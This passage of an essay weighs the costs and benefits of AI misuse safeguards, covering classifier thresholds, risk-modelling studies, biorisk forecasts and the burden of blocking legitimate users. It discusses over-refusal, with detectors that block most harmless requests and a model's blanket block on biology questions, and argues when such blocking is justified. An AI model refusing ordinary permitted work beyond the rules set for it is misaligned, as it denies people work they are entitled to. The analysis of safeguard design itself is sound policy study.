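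In the invented example, a false alarm costs $2. Suppose answering an attacker leads to a successful attack. Since three-quarters of stopped attacks would succeed anyway, a miss costs a quarter of $50,000, or $12,500. The classifier should block any request with at least a one in 6,250 chance of coming from an attacker. If a better fallback cut the cost of a false alarm to 50 cents without helping attackers, the threshold would drop to one in 25,000. A good fallback can justify a classifier that blocks more requests, because each mistaken block costs less.

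The rule works only if the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. To check a score of one in 6,250, a developer would need many thousands of similar requests and would have to know which came from attackers.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) takes a more practical approach and sets the threshold from harmless traffic alone. The developer decides what share of harmless activity the system may flag, then picks the cutoff score that flags that share. This works no matter how rare misuse is. The paper cites earlier work on monitoring AI agents in which people could review only 2% of the agents' activity, so the reviewers' time determined the limit.

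Even this method can't always deliver the share a developer wants, because some monitors give only a few scores. If 3% of harmless requests get the highest possible score, any threshold that blocks anything will block at least 3% of them. A fixed limit also controls the burden without showing whether the protection justifies it. A developer might reasonably block far fewer than 2% of harmless requests to prevent petty fraud, and far more if the model could help start an epidemic.

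Better classifiers could reduce both user burden and misuse, but the available detectors may not be good enough. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors on harmful requests and harmless ones about the same subjects. The main detectors, with thresholds set on other data, blocked most of the harmless requests. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many of the harmful ones. The study did not test complete safety systems, which combine several checks, so commercial safeguards may do better.

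### Models of misuse risk

Researchers have begun to estimate the benefit side of the formula. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the harm it is likely to cause. To estimate that harm, they start with a specific kind of attack and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then give a range for how an AI model with a given test score would change each number, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

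*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI models of the time increased the estimated harm. AI systems playing the part of experts made estimates for all nine kinds, and nine human experts also made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. At the widest gap in that scenario, the human estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the AI estimate. If the expected harm is uncertain by a factor of ten, so is the burden it can justify. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

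The estimates also depend on only two sets of test tasks. In the online discussion *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, someone involved in the work says this is probably the main limitation.

Another approach is to model a safeguard as a delay for misusers. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) estimate how long beginners would keep trying and how their chance of success grows with the hours they spend. Suppose a project takes 100 hours with an unrestricted AI model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 50. The safeguards then stop people who would spend 100 hours but not 150. This is a realistic way to estimate *s*, and it resembles how Mississippi's prescription rule probably worked. But the estimate depends on how patient misusers are, which experts can only guess.

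*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm, then adjusts the result for how openly a developer releases the model. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. Restrictions would have to cut that added harm by about 98.5% to keep it below $1 billion a year.

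That target is very demanding. If it also counted attacks that move to other models, a restriction could stop every attacker and still miss the target because 2% of them succeeded elsewhere. But the target is much less precise than it looks. The researchers chose the attack volumes, success rates and effects of restrictions themselves, and they call the figures illustrative. The $1 billion comes from a California law about single incidents, whereas almost three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from large numbers of small crimes such as phishing. The model also leaves out any benefit from AI helping defenders. The researchers therefore make only one strong claim, that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion.

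None of these models includes the burden on legitimate users. They can help a developer judge how dangerous a release would be, but a developer who relied only on them would always prefer the stricter safeguard.

### When the harm is rare and extreme

Mississippi's officials could see within two years that incidents had fallen, because police had hundreds to count. Nobody can count incidents to learn whether a safeguard prevents an attack that kills hundreds of thousands of people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities in biology. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower estimate and still 86% at the higher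 one, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence of which estimate was right.

Anterola and colleagues judged the evidence on biology too thin to estimate expected harm. They model an attack as a series of stages that must all succeed, and note that AI mostly helps with information, while much of the difficulty lies in physical work. This is only partly reassuring, because help with information alone could still multiply the risk. Suppose planning succeeds one time in ten and laboratory work one time in a thousand. If AI raises the chance of successful planning to nine in ten, the overall chance of success rises from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) adds that much laboratory skill is hard to put into words, which makes AI's contribution difficult to measure.

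Small probabilities can support a strong argument for restrictions. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages, which values each death at $12 million. If those figures describe the increase, they imply about two million deaths per epidemic.

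Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of such an epidemic by one in 100,000, even after accounting for attackers who find another way. It would save 20 lives a year on average, worth $240 million at Righetti's values. If each blocked biology question costs its user $20, the developer could block 12 million questions a year before the burden exceeded the benefit. By this reasoning, Fable 5's block on biology could have been reasonable even if nearly everyone it affected was harmless.

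### Would this justify any restriction?

The obvious objection is that this argument can justify any restriction if the imagined disaster is large enough. At the same values, lowering the risk by one in a billion is worth $24,000 a year. Nobody can distinguish a reduction that small from no reduction, so a developer could defend blocking questions about cell division, and a government could defend removing microbiology textbooks from a library.

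Defenders of the argument can answer that the restriction should be judged by how much it lowers the risk, however terrible the disaster would be. Blocking a question about cell division hardly changes an attacker's chances, but they could fall a good deal without help on a difficult step that few people understand.

Evidence can also change estimates of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after learning the results of a laboratory trial with mid-2025 models. They also expected that the risk would be twice as high if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift. Trials like these can inform estimates of around one in a hundred or a thousand, but they don't help much with one in a billion, because no trial is sensitive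 enough to test such an estimate.

Setting an acceptable level of risk for AI would at least give developers a point at which they could stop adding restrictions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators accept that remaining risk even though a crash can kill hundreds of people. But engineers can test aircraft parts and count failures over millions of flights, whereas a developer claiming to meet a limit on the risk of epidemics would rely mostly on expert opinion.

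Restrictions on research can also lead to deaths. Anthropic notes that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by studying toxic parts of snake venom, and that making live vaccines requires growing the germ that causes the disease. The safeguard in the example above saves 20 lives a year on average, but it would have no net benefit if it also delayed treatments or vaccines that would have saved 20 people a year. Those deaths would be hard to trace to the safeguard, but they should still be counted in *V*, as the epidemic is in *H*.

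Each additional restriction also needs its own justification. Suppose blocking everyone lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and blocking everyone except vetted scientists achieves 90% of that reduction. Blocking everyone else then provides $216 million of benefit, and blocking the scientists too adds only $24 million. That $24 million has to outweigh everything the scientists lose, including any treatments they would have discovered. It would justify blocking 1.2 million of their questions a year if each were worth $20, but only 24,000 if the average blocked question were worth $1,000 to a professional laboratory.
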